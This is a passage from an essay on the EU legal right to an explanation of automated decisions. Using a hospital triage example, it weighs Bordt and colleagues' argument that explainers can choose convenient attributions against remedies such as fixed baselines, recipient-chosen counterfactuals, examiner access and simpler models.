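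The law seems to require less than Günther and colleagues do. Article 86 concerns one decision, so the recipient need not learn how the program treats other patients. Suppose the hospital told the man that he would have scored 72 with a low oxygen reading. By their standard, such a counterfactual is generally uninformative for a complex model because it reveals only one more output, but it is exactly what he needs to contest the refusal.

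Their criticism is stronger against attributions, because people use these to guess outputs that nobody has computed. If the man assumed from the first list that a low reading would restore the 40 points, he would expect a score of 62 instead of 72. He would still be right that he should have seen a doctor, but the same reasoning could lead to the wrong conclusion in another case.

### When the explainer does not want a challenge

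A hospital that feared a lawsuit might prefer the list that attributes the result mainly to the X-ray, and every number in that list would be correct. Such conflicts of interest are the central concern of *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022). The paper distinguishes cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the most useful explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A developer looking for faults in her own model is in a cooperative situation, while a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue is in an adversarial one.

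Bordt and colleagues place medical diagnosis largely in the first group, because a software company and the doctors who use its product both want it to work. Triage can belong to the second group, at least after the hospital has turned a patient away.

They identify four choices that let an explainer influence the result without stating anything false: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model, and the reference data used as the baseline. Their experiments show that changing the model alone can change the explanation. On diabetes data, a linear model and a collection of decision trees agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another experiment, SHAP explanations from a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels. An outsider who saw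 only the explanations might not notice that the second classifier had learned nothing useful.

Bordt and colleagues argue that, even without deception, the party explaining a decision can choose the most convenient of many defensible explanations, and a judge would have no obvious grounds to reject it. Someone who controls the model can also deliberately make its attributions look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that complex models have no unique true reason for a decision. This is convincing when the question is which factor mattered most, since the triage example has at least two answers, but less convincing for more specific questions. For example, there is only one answer to whether the man would have seen a doctor if his record had shown a low oxygen level, and the hospital cannot change it by choosing a different baseline. The freedom to choose an explanation, which worries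 Bordt and colleagues, comes largely from laws that require one without specifying what question it should answer.

They were also writing when the AI Act was still a draft, and the law has developed since then. *Dun & Bradstreet* makes false explanations riskier because an authority can check them against material the company considers secret, but the company can still choose which true explanation to give.

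### Possible remedies

#### Fixed methods and disclosed baselines

A regulator could prescribe an attribution method, baseline and settings for each type of decision. A less intrusive rule would require the provider to record these choices in its technical documentation before using the system, so that nobody could choose them to suit a dispute. American lenders can still choose between at least two comparison groups when they explain why they refused credit.

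The recipient should also learn what the baseline is. If the hospital had to write "compared with a typical patient who can wait", the man could object that this did not explain why he was not urgent and ask for a comparison with an urgent patient. A fixed method would at least make explanations from different hospitals comparable, although a provider could still choose a model with convenient explanations, and the regulator might choose a poor method.

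#### Counterfactuals

Counterfactuals don't require dividing credit among factors, and a court can check each one by running the model once. But the explainer can choose which counterfactual to give. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in a German loan dataset with 20 features. A bank could tell an applicant to ask for a smaller loan without mentioning that she would also have been accepted if she were five years older.

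One solution is to let the recipient choose which change to test. The man could ask what would have happened with a low oxygen reading, and the hospital would have to run that case and report the result. If he didn't know what to ask, the hospital could list every change to a single entry that would have classified him as urgent. Here there is only one, a change to the oxygen reading. With many factors the list could be long, and it would miss cases in which two entries had to change together.

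Such questions could also help people game the system or copy a company's model, and reverse engineering came up as a risk in State and colleagues' interviews. The hospital could therefore limit the questions to entries that the person disputes. This would protect most of the model while letting people correct mistakes.

Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice for the future. In one test on the German data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. An applicant might follow the bank's advice for a year and then be refused because the bank has changed its model. A bank that gives such advice should say how long it will honour the advice.

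A counterfactual cannot show that a factor should count. If a program gave fewer points to people from a poor district, a patient could learn that another address would have helped him. But someone would have to examine many cases to find out whether the program treated the whole district unfairly.

#### Independent access to the model

An outside examiner can do that if she can run the model. She could take 1,000 old cases, change only the address in each, and count how many decisions change. Bordt and colleagues recommend that such examiners ignore the provider's explanations and design their own tests. An examiner who can only enter cases and read the results could still make many checks, though researchers still need to establish which legal questions can be answered this way. With the program's code and training data, she could also check how the provider built the model.

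They go further and call explanations useless once an examiner has access. That may be true for the examiner, but an authority cannot investigate every refusal. The man himself needs some information before he has a reason to complain, and the authority learns from his complaint where to look.

Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes proposals for layered transparency, in which individuals would receive meaningful information about decisions made about them, while regulators and independent experts would have deeper access to the system. He also reports concerns that authorities in some countries lack the money and expertise to examine complex models. Such access also won't help the man much unless the hospital has kept the version of the program that assessed him.

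#### A simpler model

If lawmakers want to leave the deployer no discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to banning opaque models for the decision in question. They expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in adversarial situations.

In the triage example, the only opaque part is the network that reads the X-ray. The hospital could print in its letter the point system, the man's three values and the rule that a low oxygen reading is worth 50 points for a patient with heart failure. He could then find the mistake and work out the correct score himself, without an attribution.
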